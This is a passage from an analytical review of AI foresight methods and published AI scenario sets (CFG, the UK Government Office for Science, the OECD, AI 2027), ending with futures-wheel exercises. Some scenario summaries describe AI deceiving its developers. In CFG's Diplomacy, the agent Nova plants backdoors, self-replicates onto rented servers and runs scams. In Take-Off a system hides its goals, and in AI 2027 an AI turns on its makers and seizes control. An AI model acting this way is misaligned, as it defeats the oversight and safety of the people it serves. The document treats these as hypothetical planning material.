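The result is 512 × 5/8 × 7/8 × 3/4 = 210 combinations. If CFG had removed only the contradiction, 448 would have remained. Judgements about plausibility and relevance account for the other 238 exclusions.

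The team reduced 210 combinations to about ten groups without stating a rule for doing so. It discussed which kinds of future the set had to include, including an escalating contest between the United States and China, with automated AI research, a small American lead and no treaty. It then asked whether changing another parameter, such as alignment, would alter what decision-makers needed to know. If not, it merged the variant into an existing story. With the rivalry parameter set to "yes", 12 of the 210 combinations fit the description of the US-China contest.

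CFG consulted 20 outside experts from academia, civil society and government, and their feedback changed the set further. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but some feedback suggested that countries might act more cautiously and settle into a long stand-off, so CFG wrote both endings. The published set has five scenarios with two endings each.

### Errors in the exclusions

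CFG's explanation of the third rule doesn't match how the rule was coded. The team says it wanted to keep the futures in which people misuse open-weight models and drop those without large-scale misuse. That would mean excluding combinations of powerful open-weight models and strong guardrails, but the coded rule excludes those with weak guardrails, which are the futures the team wanted to keep. Either version removes a quarter of the combinations and leaves 210, but 70 of the 210 would differ. In the published scenarios, the team seems to have followed its explanation rather than the coded rule, because one ending, Decentralised Mayhem, involves a wave of AI-driven cyberattacks.

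The second rule has a different fault. In explaining it, CFG describes a narrow American lead as a lead of at least one year, the reverse of its own definition. The rule makes sense only with the original definition, because an American company could be a year ahead of everyone, including its Chinese rivals, without contradiction.

Even then, the rule excludes too much. Suppose a Chinese developer is a year ahead of all others. The top American developer is then less than a year ahead of China, so on a literal reading this future has both a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead. The rule excludes it unless there is a safety agreement. A policymaker might well want to consider a clear Chinese lead, but CFG's parameters don't properly represent one.

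The first rule also means that in every remaining combination without automated AI research, someone has found a way to align AI systems whose work people can no longer judge. This is odd, because a world where AI progresses slowly and alignment remains unsolved seems at least as likely. The rule does no harm if readers take it to mean that alignment hardly matters in slow scenarios, rather than that it has been solved.

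These errors probably did little damage to the published stories, because the team did not derive the stories mechanically from the surviving combinations. For the same reason, the figure of 512 is weak evidence of how thoroughly the team explored the possibilities.

### Sorting the combinations with a survey and an algorithm

In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), of the National Intelligence University in the United States, used a survey and a computer for much of the sorting. They divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions. Six concern the technology, such as how capable it becomes and how soon. Three concern competition and risk, and five concern control, including technical safety and international governance.

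Each dimension has three or four possible conditions. Four dimensions have four conditions and ten have three, so there are 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations. The paper gives the total number of conditions as 47, but its tables list 46, which also fits its count of combinations.

The researchers asked people to rate how likely each condition was and how much it would affect society and security. They received 79 sets of answers on likelihood and 42 on impact. Fewer people may have answered the impact questions because they were harder and called for more speculation. Respondents came from AI companies, universities, risk research, government and online forums about AI alignment, and they reported their own expertise. These are some of the average scores, on a scale of 0 to 100.

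| Condition | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff, from human level to superintelligence within days or less | 88 | 45 |
| AI arms race between countries | 86 | 67 |
| AI systems that seek influence or power | 84 | 65 |
| Misaligned goals as the main technical risk | 70 | 74 |
| Advanced AI in under 20 years | 78 | 42 |
| Advanced AI in 20 to 40 years | 59 | 66 |
| Advanced AI in over 40 years | 34 | 43 |
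| International cooperation on AI | 13 | 37 |

The respondents considered a fast takeoff the most consequential condition but gave it a below-average chance. They rated an arms race as both damaging and fairly likely. Answers varied widely among people with only basic knowledge and were closer to the average among those with more expertise. The sample is small, partly self-selected and from 2022, so the scores are better evidence of what this community worried about then than of what will happen.

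The likelihood scores are also not probabilities. The three timelines are mutually exclusive, but their scores add up to 151 because the researchers told respondents to judge each condition separately.

To build scenarios, Kilian and colleagues paired each condition with the others and averaged each pair's impact scores and likelihood scores. They then used k-means, a clustering algorithm, to sort the pairs into four groups with similar averages, having chosen the number of groups themselves. They assigned each condition to the group where it scored highest and wrote a story for each group. The stories range from Balancing Act, with low capability and low impact, to Emergence, with a fast takeoff during an arms race.

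Averaging is a poor way to combine likelihoods. AGI has a likelihood score of 51 and a competitive, moderately fast takeoff has 55, so the pair gets the average, 53. But two conditions cannot be more likely to occur together than the less likely one is to occur at all. If the scores were probabilities and the conditions were independent, the chance of both would be about 28 per cent.

A related weakness is that the clustering groups pairs that are about equally serious and equally likely, whether or not one would lead to the other. In the scenario Accelerating Change, safety standards and governance improve while technology giants take control of whole industries and rival blocs compete. This future is possible, but the writers had to explain how it would come about because the scores do not show this.

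The consistency check seems to have removed little more than pairs of conditions within the same dimension. The researchers report 1,120 pairs after removing redundant and inconsistent ones. The 46 conditions form 981 pairs across different dimensions. Adding the three conditions about superintelligence that the appendix also defines brings the number to 1,119, almost the reported total. If the check did remove so little, the scenarios come from the researchers' framework, the survey scores and the choice of four groups, with hardly any test of whether their parts fit together.

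### Who decides what is implausible?

Critics can object that morphological analysis makes a team's assumptions look like results. If members cannot imagine two things happening together, they mark the pair as implausible, and a systematic procedure then deletes every future that contains it. CFG acknowledges that judgements of plausibility and relevance vary between people. It tried to compensate by challenging its own assumptions in structured discussions and by asking outside experts which plausible futures it had missed.

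A comparison of the British and European scenario sets supports the objection. CFG excluded an escalating US–China rivalry without automated AI research as unrealistic, but the Government Office for Science published a similar scenario, Open Frontier. In it, AI progress slows and AI research is not fully automated, yet the world splits into American and Chinese spheres and cyberwarfare between states drives escalation. The match is imperfect because CFG's definition of rivalry requires huge government projects on both sides, and a threefold speed-up would already count as automated research. Still, two careful teams using the same basic method disagreed on whether a serious contest needs explosive progress.

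The Government Office for Science generally assumes across its five scenarios that more capable AI will lead to more adoption. Adoption scores at least 4 in all three scenarios with medium or high capability. The Office acknowledges that laws, costs or organisational habits could hold adoption back even if capability grows. A department that relied on these scenarios alone would therefore never consider a future in which powerful AI exists but most organisations barely use it.

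Outside experts can catch such gaps, but only if they think differently from the team. CFG excluded people with direct ties to industry to avoid commercial influence, whereas the advisers and reviewers of the 2026 British set included people from Google DeepMind and IBM. At least two experts advised both projects, so agreement between the two sets is weaker evidence than it would be if the projects had shared no advisers.

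Defenders of morphological analysis reply that every scenario writer makes such assumptions, and that this method at least makes them visible. How much readers can see depends on how much of the analysis the team publishes.

| Scenario set | Possible combinations | What the team published about the narrowing | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science, 2023 | 32 | The number left at each stage, but no list of rejected pairs | 5 |
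| Government Office for Science, 2026 | 15,625 | A comparison with the earlier set, but no counts | 5 |
| CFG | 512 | Four rules that remove 302 combinations, and a description of the later discussions | 5 |
| Kilian and colleagues | 15,116,544 | Survey scores and a clustering procedure | 4 |

Even with its errors, CFG's set is the best evidence for the defenders. A reader who believes that governments would race even without automated AI research can drop the fourth rule and recalculate. This raises the number of surviving combinations from 210 to 252, and the reader can then look through the 42 additional ones for a future that deserves a story. When a writer goes straight to five storylines, readers can't find out what the writer ruled out or why.

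The defence is weaker for the rest of the process. The step from 210 combinations to ten groups has no stated rule, so nobody can recalculate it. The method also doesn't expose a factor that the team never listed, because a missing factor leaves no rejected combinations to inspect. Morphological analysis can therefore let readers inspect the first cut without making the choice of scenarios neutral.

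Teams could get more out of the method with little extra work by having a second panel judge the pairs of outcomes without seeing the first panel's answers. GO-Science's five factors of 2023 produced only 40 pairs, few enough to make this practical. Any pair that only one panel accepted would be a good candidate for a scenario, because informed people would disagree about whether it could happen.

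## What futures do the published AI scenarios describe?

The published scenarios range from a future in which AI disappoints its investors but stays useful to one in which it takes control of the world. The main sets are five scenarios for 2030 from the UK Government Office for Science, five with two endings each from Özcan and colleagues at CFG, and four paths for AI capability from the OECD. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, is instead a single detailed story that forks near its end.

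| Scenario | Set and horizon | Pace of progress | Who controls the leading AI | Safety | Jobs | Geopolitics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | British, 2030 | Slows after 2028 | US developers, narrowly ahead | Defences mostly keep up | Losses in junior posts and a few sectors | China catches up |
| Open Frontier | British, 2030 | Slows after 2028 | Many companies and countries | Attackers ahead, some rogue systems | Layoffs in exposed sectors | American and Chinese spheres |
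| Augmented Growth | British, 2030 | Continues | Several US companies | Mostly secure | Stable unemployment | Safety standards among allies |
| Transformation Economy | British, 2030 | Continues | Two US companies | Mostly safe, with serious misuse | Recession-level unemployment | Britain more dependent on the US |
| Take-Off | British, 2030 | Accelerates | A US public-private partnership | Leading system hides its goals | Unemployment above recession levels | Arms race |
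| Plateau | CFG, 2029 | Levels off, at least at first | Many developers, strong open models | Cybercrime contained or rampant | Gradual change | Trade war, fading arms race |
| Big AI | CFG, 2029 | Gradual | Three US companies | Useful but fallible agents | Rising unemployment | US well ahead |
| Diplomacy | CFG, 2031 or 2032 | Fast, then restrained | Companies under government limits | Rogue system alarms the world | Widening automation | Treaty or shaky pause |
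| Arms Race | CFG, 2028 or 2029 | Fast | US and Chinese state-backed projects | Neglected | Junior programmers hit first | War or three rival blocs |
| Take-off | CFG, 2032 | Explosive | One US and one Chinese developer, later the AI itself | AI mostly benign or in revolt | Few jobs left | US and China nearly level |
| Four trajectories | OECD, 2030 | Stalls, slows, continues or accelerates | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |
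| *AI 2027* | Single story, about 2030 | Explosive in 2027 | One US company | Leading system turns on its makers | Junior programmers hit first | US–China race |

AI takes over most programming even when progress slows, and in Slow Burn it writes nearly all code by 2030. Beginners usually suffer first, because firms can give their routine tasks to AI and keep experienced staff. The United States and China remain rivals in both sets of scenarios, even in the more cooperative futures. Criminals use AI whether progress is slow or fast.

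The slow futures also share a financial crash. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, falling valuations of AI companies hurt the wider market in 2028. In CFG's A Bright Winter, one of the endings of Plateau, AI shares collapse about a year earlier. People keep using AI after the crash in all three, so a government that took a crash as the end of AI's effects on work would stop preparing too early.

The British and Centre for Future Generations (CFG) scenario sets share advisers, which makes their agreement weaker evidence, and similar overlaps link them to *AI 2027* and the OECD paper. In *The future of AI*, CFG thanks Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the writers of *AI 2027*, for their advice. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, contributed to CFG's set and reviewed the British one. The British set and the OECD paper also describe robots in the same words in their fastest futures.

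### How slow and how fast?

The OECD distinguishes its trajectories partly by the length of the tasks AI can handle. If progress stalls, systems in 2030 can do tasks that would take a person hours, but they need a lot of prompting and checking. If progress slows, they can do some tasks that would take a person days, if the tasks are clearly defined. If progress continues, they can complete many computer-based professional tasks that might take a person a month, and they need only general directions. If progress accelerates, they match or surpass people at cognitive work and can revise their own plans.

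The three British trajectories resemble the last three of these, and none is a stall. The OECD concluded that the evidence available up to October 2025 could not rule out any of its four paths. It reports estimates that developers could, by 2030, train a model with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. But it notes that recent gains in reasoning are greatest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, and may not carry over to other work. Progress could also stall if customers did not value the improvements enough to pay for ever larger training runs.

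Both teams expect companies to find new uses for existing systems whatever happens, so they disagree only about whether the best models could stop improving. The British team wrote eight months after the OECD's cut-off date, so its evidence could include the 12-hour time horizon. If progress stalled now, AI would still be above the level where the OECD's lowest path levels off. The OECD's description of a stall is therefore out of date, but this does not show that a later stall is impossible.

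The OECD's main addition is a way to describe uneven progress. It rates AI from 1 to 5 on nine scales:

- language
- social interaction
- problem solving
- creativity
- metacognition and critical thinking, which includes judging one's own reasoning
- knowledge, learning and memory
- vision
- physical manipulation
- robotic intelligence, meaning the ability to act independently in a natural environment

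Level 5 is equivalent to human performance. The best systems of late 2024 reached level 2 or 3 on every scale.

Each trajectory also has two variants. Those of the second are Simple Robots and Socially-Limited AI, and those of the third are Forgetful AI and Digital-Only AI. A single overall capability score can hide the differences between variants. An AI that worked only on computers would threaten accountants' jobs long before plumbers', while one with poor social skills might take over a negotiator's paperwork but not the meetings. The scales end at human level, so they cannot show how far a superintelligent system exceeds it.

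The Centre for Future Generations concludes that there is no business-as-usual scenario, even if AI progress slows, because wide use of existing AI would already change work and culture. Its Plateau scenario, which has two endings, does not clearly support this claim. In A Bright Winter, the last giant training run brings only modest gains and society has time to adapt. In Decentralised Mayhem, the same run succeeds, a rival releases a similar model openly, and hackers remove its safeguards, so the disruption follows a breakthrough that ended the plateau. Open Frontier is the better example of disruption without rapid progress, because its problems come from cheap, widely available systems whose development has slowed.

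### Who controls the systems?

Open-weight models are strong in both Open Frontier and Plateau because slower progress at the frontier gives other developers time to catch up. The scenarios with fast progress share no such pattern, and the two sets differ on whether anyone still publishes powerful models in them.

In the British Take-Off, the main developers stop releasing open-weight systems to protect their lead and limit misuse. The American government gets the newest systems first. Britain and America's other partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance get limited access several months later, and the public waits several months more. In CFG's Take-off, a Chinese company openly publishes two of its three superintelligent models. Terrorists use one to design a virus and release it at an airport, and the authorities only just prevent an epidemic. A ban on publishing such models might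 have prevented that attack, but it would change little in the British Take-Off, where the main developers have already stopped releasing them.

In Decentralised Mayhem, a scenario by Özcan and colleagues, the United States, the European Union and China ban the open release of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That threshold is less than a quarter of CFG's own estimate of the compute used to train Grok 3, so the law would cover models far weaker than the one that caused the trouble. The ban comes too late because people already have copies.

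The sets also differ on where the danger of concentrated power lies. In Big AI, three American companies hold about 85 per cent of the market for advanced systems by mid-2027. In the ending called Silicon Blackmail, the companies respond to stricter European data rules by threatening to reduce or withdraw their services, and the EU weakens the rules. American states that propose audits of AI used in hiring and lending face similar threats. In the British Take-Off, by contrast, the government has drawn the leading companies into a partnership that controls access. A competition authority would have more to do in Big AI, while a foreign ministry would have to bargain for access in Take-Off.

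The Government Office for Science finds that a few companies will probably continue to dominate the frontier. The Open Frontier scenario, in which many companies and countries compete there, departs from that expectation. Treating the five scenarios as equally likely would therefore ignore the office's judgement.

### Why better AI need not mean fewer jobs

The British scores, each from 1 to 5, show that job losses do not simply follow capability.

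| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

(The access score for Slow Burn is 3 in the scenario itself but 2 in the annex that compares the editions.)

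AI is weaker in Open Frontier than in Augmented Growth, but it displaces more workers. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are an even better comparison, because their AI systems are almost identical and can automate most tasks that a remote worker could perform. In Augmented Growth, law, social expectations and a shortage of computing power keep people involved, and most firms use AI to produce more. Unemployment stays stable, and real wages grow at rates last seen in the 2000s. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate many of the jobs that can be done remotely, and only half of the displaced workers find new jobs.

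For a labour ministry, this makes employers' behaviour at least as important to watch as the latest test scores. In Augmented Growth, scarce computing power holds back growth but also slows the automation of jobs, a conflict the office does not discuss. A government that built data centres to raise growth could remove one of the things protecting its workers.

The sets also differ on how mass unemployment affects the economy. In Transformation Economy, lost wages and the flow of profits out of Britain almost cancel the growth that AI brings. In the British Take-Off, the economy grows rapidly despite even higher unemployment, because investment booms and the owners of capital spend more. CFG's The Agent Economy, an ending of Big AI, also combines rapid growth with high unemployment, this time in the United States, where agents do an estimated 40 per cent of cognitive work by 2029. Ownership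 partly explains the contrast with Transformation Economy. In The Agent Economy, the profits go to American companies, so much of the income stays in the United States.

### Accidents and cooperation

Governments in both sets cooperate only after something has gone wrong. CFG's most detailed example is Diplomacy, in which an AI agent called Nova secretly builds backdoors into its developer's systems while helping to improve their security. Months later, after the company has released Nova to millions of people, one user tells it to make quick profits from cryptocurrency. Nova finds a backdoor and copies itself to rented servers. The copies make about $140,000, mostly through scams, before the company and the American military shut them down.

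The damage is small, but the public is frightened and governments agree to fund safety research together. In 2029, the United States and China agree to stop their companies from publicly releasing more capable models. Earlier accidents also lead to the shared safety standards in Augmented Growth.

An accident may not always bring governments together. In the British Take-Off, the leading system conceals its goals so well that incidents look isolated, and competition gives people a reason to dismiss them. In CFG's Take-off, the airport attack leads to tighter control of biology laboratories and more disinfection of public buildings, but AI development continues. One possible reason for the difference is that people could blame terrorists for the airport attack, whereas Nova's copies acted without anyone's supervision.

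The two endings of Diplomacy also show how a safety measure can backfire. In Licensed Utopia, researchers learn to detect deception inside AI systems, and a treaty then lets licensed companies build advanced models, subject to inspection and a 25 per cent tax. In Unstable Pause, developers switch to systems that do not reason in readable text. The 2029 agreement protects the public from dangerous models by forbidding their release, but it also slows safety research, because outside researchers cannot study the new models and have to test their ideas on older ones, which may be too simple to hide anything.

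A scenario's end date affects how much of the danger readers see. The British Take-Off scenario ends in 2030 with critical infrastructure under the control of a misaligned system, meaning one whose goals its makers did not intend. The office mentions devastating harm only as a possibility for the following decade. CFG continues to 2032, and its Loss of Control scenario shows how a takeover might unfold, though each additional year involves more guesswork.

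### One detailed story or a set?

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research. China steals one of its models early in 2027, and soon afterwards OpenBrain has systems that program better than any person. In the autumn, staff find evidence that their newest AI is working against them, and a small committee must decide whether to slow down. In one ending, the company keeps racing, and AI kills nearly everyone around 2030. In the other, it slows down and regains control of its AI, but a handful of people then hold enormous power.

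A single story can explain how one event leads to the next. The British Take-Off scenario says that a misaligned system has gained control of critical infrastructure, but explains how in only a few lines. *AI 2027* has to say who gave its AI system power, what those people knew at the time and when they could still have stopped. It also gives dates, so readers can check the story against events as the years pass.

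Each event added to a scenario makes the whole story less likely. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 per cent. Readers can easily forget this because a detailed story feels more convincing than a vague one. The year in the title adds to the problem, since by early 2026 Kokotajlo's own median date for a comparable programming milestone was more than a year later than the story's.

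CFG separates events that *AI 2027* combines. China steals an American model in Arms Race, while AI automates research and deceives its makers in Take-off. A security official can therefore ask what a theft would change without assuming that AI is about to become superintelligent. CFG's scenarios still specify months, name companies and include turning points, so a set of scenarios can keep some of the advantages of a story. But a set has less room for each scenario, and CFG sometimes gives little reason for a turning point. In Arms Race, China invades Taiwan in one ending and blockades it in the other, and CFG doesn't explain why its leaders chose differently.

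Planners will learn more from *AI 2027* about where a disaster could be stopped, but they need a set of scenarios to test whether a policy works in several kinds of world.

### What the teams left out

In 2026 the British office again left out any new policy by its own government. This suits scenarios used for testing, but the office did not follow the rule fully. In Augmented Growth, the most hopeful scenario in the set, allies including the Five Eyes countries have set shared safety standards. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes, so its government must have helped to set the standards or at least accepted them, which is the kind of action the rule excludes. A department using the scenario should ask which British decisions it already assumes.

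CFG lets every government act in its scenarios. The UK AI Security Institute coordinates international work in the Diplomacy scenario, for example, and the EU offers 35 per cent of the capacity of its new computing centres for safety research. This makes the scenarios more realistic, but a policymaker who wants to test a new European measure first has to remove the European measures CFG has already included.

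Even Augmented Growth, which the office added for balance, leaves some people worse off. Many workers lose cognitive skills and cannot do their jobs when the systems fail, some lower-skilled jobs become less rewarding, and countries suspect each other of breaking the safety rules. CFG has more hopeful endings, including A Bright Winter and Licensed Utopia, but no British scenario from either edition is simply good. The British scenarios are therefore useful for testing weak points, but less helpful to a minister who wants to know what success would look like.

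The two *AI Pathways* from the Foresight Institute, an American non-profit, start from futures that people might want. In Tool AI, people build powerful systems for particular purposes and remain in charge of them, instead of building general agents that act on their own. In d/acc, roughly "decentralised and defensive acceleration", many groups develop technology and prioritise whatever protects people from attack. Such futures give planners something to aim for. Planners also face the question of why competing companies and governments would hold back, which CFG's Arms Race scenario makes hard to avoid.

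The scenarios treat social life less systematically than technology and power. The British critical uncertainties do not centre on it, so the Government Office for Science suggests that departments develop several themes themselves, including job satisfaction, inequality, loneliness and participation in education. CFG has no core parameter for these either, but its stories include more of everyday life. In Diplomacy, millions of people limit their use of AI and support businesses that guarantee human service. In The Agent Economy, some customers pay extra for work done by people. Neither team made such behaviour a factor that varies between scenarios, so readers cannot use either set to compare a society that embraces AI with one that rejects the same technology.

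Poorer countries also play a small part, mainly as markets. In Open Frontier, for example, Chinese systems become the standard in most regions outside the United States and Europe. Neither set includes much about the choices of governments such as Kenya's or Bangladesh's.

### The society that AI arrives in

Virmajoki and Laakkonen argue that scenarios about AI must be paired with scenarios about the society in which it arrives, using atomic technology as an example. Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, months before the Second World War. Governments at war wanted a bomb and had one by 1945, while the first nuclear power station to supply an electricity grid opened only in 1954. If the discovery had come in a peaceful decade, power stations might have come first. Someone in 1938 who predicted every technical step correctly but assumed continued peace would still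 have misjudged how people would use the technology.

The AI scenario sets are open to the same criticism, though not equally. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy already show one technology producing two economies, but the differences between them, such as how firms use AI, are responses to AI. The country into which AI is introduced is much the same in both. CFG includes more changes that are independent of AI, such as a trade war, worsening relations between America and Europe, and Russian gains in Ukraine. But each change belongs to a particular storyline, so readers cannot vary them separately.

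Suppose the labour ministry paired Transformation Economy with two societies. In one, a large generation retires and employers cannot fill their vacancies. In the other, youth unemployment is already high and few people trust the government. The same AI might relieve the labour shortage in the first and start a political crisis in the second, so the ministry would need different policies even if it knew exactly what AI could do.

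Pairing increases the number of scenarios planners must handle, since three AI trajectories and three societies make nine. It also requires them to separate AI from society, although the two influence each other. AI will change employment and trust, for example. Over four years, planners can manage this separation for slow factors such as the age of the population, but less easily for politics. They already have material for the AI half of the pairing. The OECD's trajectories describe capability alone, and the British office has published its three capability trajectories separately so that departments can use them without the rest of the scenarios.

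### Should scenarios revolve around AGI?

Foresight teams disagree about how much attention artificial general intelligence (AGI) deserves. The Government Office for Science tells policymakers not to "over-fixate" on it, because the term has no agreed definition and AI could transform society before anyone builds AGI. Sarma and colleagues at RAND want governments to prepare for AGI as a contingency. The OECD includes AGI and superintelligence, but only as two variants of its fastest trajectory. In the Take-off scenario by Özcan and colleagues, a company announces AGI in late 2027, and experts disagree about whether the claim is true.

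The British publication contains two definitions of AGI. Its glossary defines AGI as human-level performance or better on most cognitive tasks, while one of its annexes cites a stricter definition that requires a system to be able to do any cognitive task a person can. By the glossary's definition, AGI has arrived in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, where AI matches an average person on most cognitive tasks, but by the stricter one it has arrived only in Take-Off, if at all. A government that had promised to act "when AGI arrives" could therefore spend years disputing whether it had arrived.

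Those who want to keep a threshold also have a good argument, because automated AI research could make a plan based on gradual change fail within months. The British scenarios depend on this possibility. In the middle trajectory, AI automates a large part of AI research, but shortages of computing power and good data reduce the returns. In Take-Off, automated research produces better automated researchers, and progress accelerates. The office has therefore dropped AGI as a threshold but kept automated research. Automated research is the more useful threshold because a government can ask companies how much of their research AI does and how much that speeds up the work.

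## How does a futures wheel trace the social effects of AI?

Published AI scenarios leave readers to work out many of the social effects. A labour ministry that has read about mass automation, for example, still needs to know how automation would affect schools, courts and the tax office. Drawing a futures wheel around one change from a scenario is an easy way to begin.

### Drawing the wheel

1. State the change. The group writes one event or trend in the middle of the page, worded precisely enough for everyone to picture the same thing.
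2. Ask what follows. The leader writes each direct consequence at the end of a short spoke.
3. Finish the ring before starting the next. The leader then asks what would follow from each entry in it.
4. Test the entries, and remove or reword any that the group finds implausible.
5. Mark each entry as good, bad or neutral.
6. Add responses to the harmful entries.

The drawing and the test come from Glenn. The marking and the responses are part of a version for teams that assess the effects of an AI product. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) tried out this version alongside other brainstorming methods in ten workshops with 54 people, which they describe in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*. In their version, the change in the middle of the wheel is that the product has become mainstream.

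When the first ring is full, the leader tells the group to forget the change in the middle. People who keep thinking about AI tend to list more of its direct effects. If they think only about "firms stop hiring beginners", they may consider parents, universities and landlords. Finishing each ring before starting the next also keeps the group from following one exciting chain and leaving the rest of the page empty.

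A group can write down every suggestion quickly and edit the wheel afterwards, or it can discuss each suggestion first and add it only if everyone finds it plausible. Peter Wagschal, who named the second method the rule of unanimity in 1981, argued that groups need some restraint because a wheel leads so quickly to surprising consequences.

The rule's drawback is that it gives every member a veto. Suppose each person has a 90 per cent chance of accepting an idea. If they judge independently, a group of four will admit it about 66 per cent of the time and a group of 12 only 28 per cent. These figures are rough, because people in a real discussion influence one another, but a large and varied group will probably reject more ideas. Organisers invite varied groups because the members know different things, and an idea that only a nurse finds plausible may be one the others needed to hear. The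 leader can keep the rejected ideas on a separate sheet, with the reason for each objection.

### A wheel for Transformation Economy

From 2029 onwards in the British scenario Transformation Economy, AI can automate most tasks that a remote worker could do. The table puts that event at the centre of a small wheel. Most entries come from the Government Office for Science's narrative, which does not arrange them in rings. Entries marked with an asterisk are not in the narrative.

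| First-order consequence | Second-order consequence | Third-order consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Most firms automate many remote jobs | Unemployment rises and wages fall | Consumers spend less; welfare spending rises; tax receipts fall |
| Firms in many sectors hire far fewer beginners | Young people lose their way into the professions | Experienced staff become scarce as older ones leave; fewer students choose those subjects* |
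| British firms depend on foreign AI suppliers | Profits flow overseas | Economic growth slows; tax receipts fall* |
| Anyone can get expert technical help | Many firms that act as middlemen collapse | Customers pay fewer fees*; tax receipts fall* |
| Health services use AI for diagnosis and care plans | Patients get better treatment | Fewer people are too ill to work* |

The row about beginners follows the same chain of effects as the ministry's earlier wheel about junior programmers, but across many professions. Firms in the scenario still want experts, so a profession could have unemployed graduates and unfilled senior posts at the same time. A ministry that looked only at total vacancies might conclude that the profession was healthy.

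An entry on the wheel can be good for one person and bad for another. Expert technical help for everyone, for example, is good for a tenant who needs a legal letter but bad for the solicitor who used to write it. It also creates work for whoever has to answer the letter, and in the scenario easy access to this help overwhelms institutions. Marking an entry with a single colour for good or bad hides these differences, so the group should also note who gains and who loses.

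Policy responses have consequences too. The ministry could pay firms to keep entry-level jobs, but some firms might claim the money for people they would have hired anyway, and others might hire trainees without teaching them much. If the policy is expensive, the group can put it at the centre of a second wheel before recommending it.

The wheel also depends on the assumption that employers will use AI to replace people, which its centre does not mention. In Augmented Growth, most firms use similar AI to produce more, and rising wages increase consumer spending and so the demand for builders and hotel staff. The entry "consumers spend less" therefore depends on the employers' decision as well as on what AI can do. A group that starts with the technology alone should draw two wheels, or write the employers' decision into the centre.

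### How large a wheel becomes

If every entry has five consequences, there are 5 entries in the first ring, 25 in the second and 125 in the third, or 155 altogether. A group that spent two minutes on each would need more than five hours. A fourth ring would add 625 entries.

Real groups write far fewer. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, asked teams of three or four young chatbot users to draw three-ring wheels about an AI companion. The five teams that started from a list of risks written by AI practitioners averaged 15.6 risks, with 5.2 in each ring, so each risk led on average to only one in the next ring. The researchers counted only risks, so the wheels may have contained other entries. Six teams that started from a list written by AI agents added more risks in the outer rings, but still averaged only 21.1 in total.

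Some organisers limit the branching. In instructions from the European Commission, the group selects some of the first-order consequences, and each participant adds one or two second-order consequences to each of these. Groups that want a third ring first choose the two most interesting entries in each of several categories, such as social or economic effects. This makes the exercise manageable, but choosing the most interesting entries risks leaving out more harmful ones. A tired group will probably choose a striking story about a rogue chatbot over a slow decline in pension contributions, even though the decline could harm more people.

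### When several chains reach the same effect

Suppose the central event has happened and each link in the wheel then holds with a probability of 0.7. The probability that a third-order chain holds is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34.

In a full wheel of 155 entries, each reached by only one route, about 59 would come true on average. A group that treats its wheel as a description of the future would therefore be wrong about most entries, even though every link was more likely than not.

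But several chains can lead to the same effect. In the table, "tax receipts fall" appears at the end of three chains: through unemployment, through profits that flow overseas and through the collapse of middlemen. If the chains are independent, the probability that at least one holds is

1 − (1 − 0.34)³ = 0.72, using the unrounded value of 0.343.

When the group draws the wheel as a tree, falling tax receipts appear as three separate entries, each with a probability of 0.34, and the group might dismiss all three as unlikely. Merging them into one entry with three arrows pointing to it turns the tree into a web and makes it clear that the effect is more likely than any one of the chains leading to it.

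The figure of 0.72 is probably too high for this wheel, because the chains are not independent. All three become less likely if British firms adopt AI slowly. If the three chains shared their first link, the probability would be 0.7 × (1 − 0.51³), or about 0.61. If they always held or failed together, it would be 0.34 again. A group that cannot tell how closely its chains are connected can at least use the range from 0.34 to 0.72.

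Repeated entries are easy to overlook. In Glenn's example wheel, about ever smaller and cheaper communication devices, "life more complex" appears twice in the second ring. His chapter also includes a wheel that the consultant David Snyder drew with the US National Security Agency. Snyder allowed for such overlaps by using single, double and triple lines for first-, second- and third-order links, so one entry could belong to more than one order. The agency's need for more software money, for example, was a direct result of rising software costs and a less direct result of dependence on contractors.

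A web with too many lines becomes unreadable, so it is easier to draw the tree first and then look for entries to merge. This search may also turn up contradictions. Snyder's wheel contained both "more control" and "less control", and Glenn regards this as useful because it showed that managers could react to the same event in opposite ways. Similarly, in the AI wheel, better health care would let more people work and pay tax, while the other chains reduce tax receipts. An economist would have to estimate which effect is larger, because the wheel does not show their sizes.

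### What groups have done with AI

Aspen Digital's *Second and Third Order Effects of A.I* describes an exercise on the same kind of question. Aspen Digital, a programme of the American non-profit Aspen Institute, brought together people from technology, universities, philanthropy and the arts for two and a half days in Hawaii in August 2024. They first picked technologies that had transformed society over the previous 75 years, such as home air conditioning, the washing machine and satellite navigation, and traced their indirect effects. Later they built scenarios about AI. The report refers to "a series of foresight methods" but doesn't mention a futures wheel, so the exercise offers evidence about how hard it is to think of indirect effects but little about how well the wheel works.

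With hindsight, the participants could connect a past technology to effects several steps away. They found this much harder with AI, producing few third-order effects even when asked for them and returning instead to its direct effects on the economy, democracy and the media. Aspen Digital attributes this to people still coming to terms with the AI of the day. Many participants had also spent years campaigning about harms from technology and were tired of unresolved arguments.

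They did find some, including the "Last Masters" problem, in which AI takes over junior tasks, the next generation gets too little training, and expertise disappears. The British scenario, which appeared two years later, has nearly the same chain in its part about beginners. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, since both groups could have picked up the idea from the same public debate.

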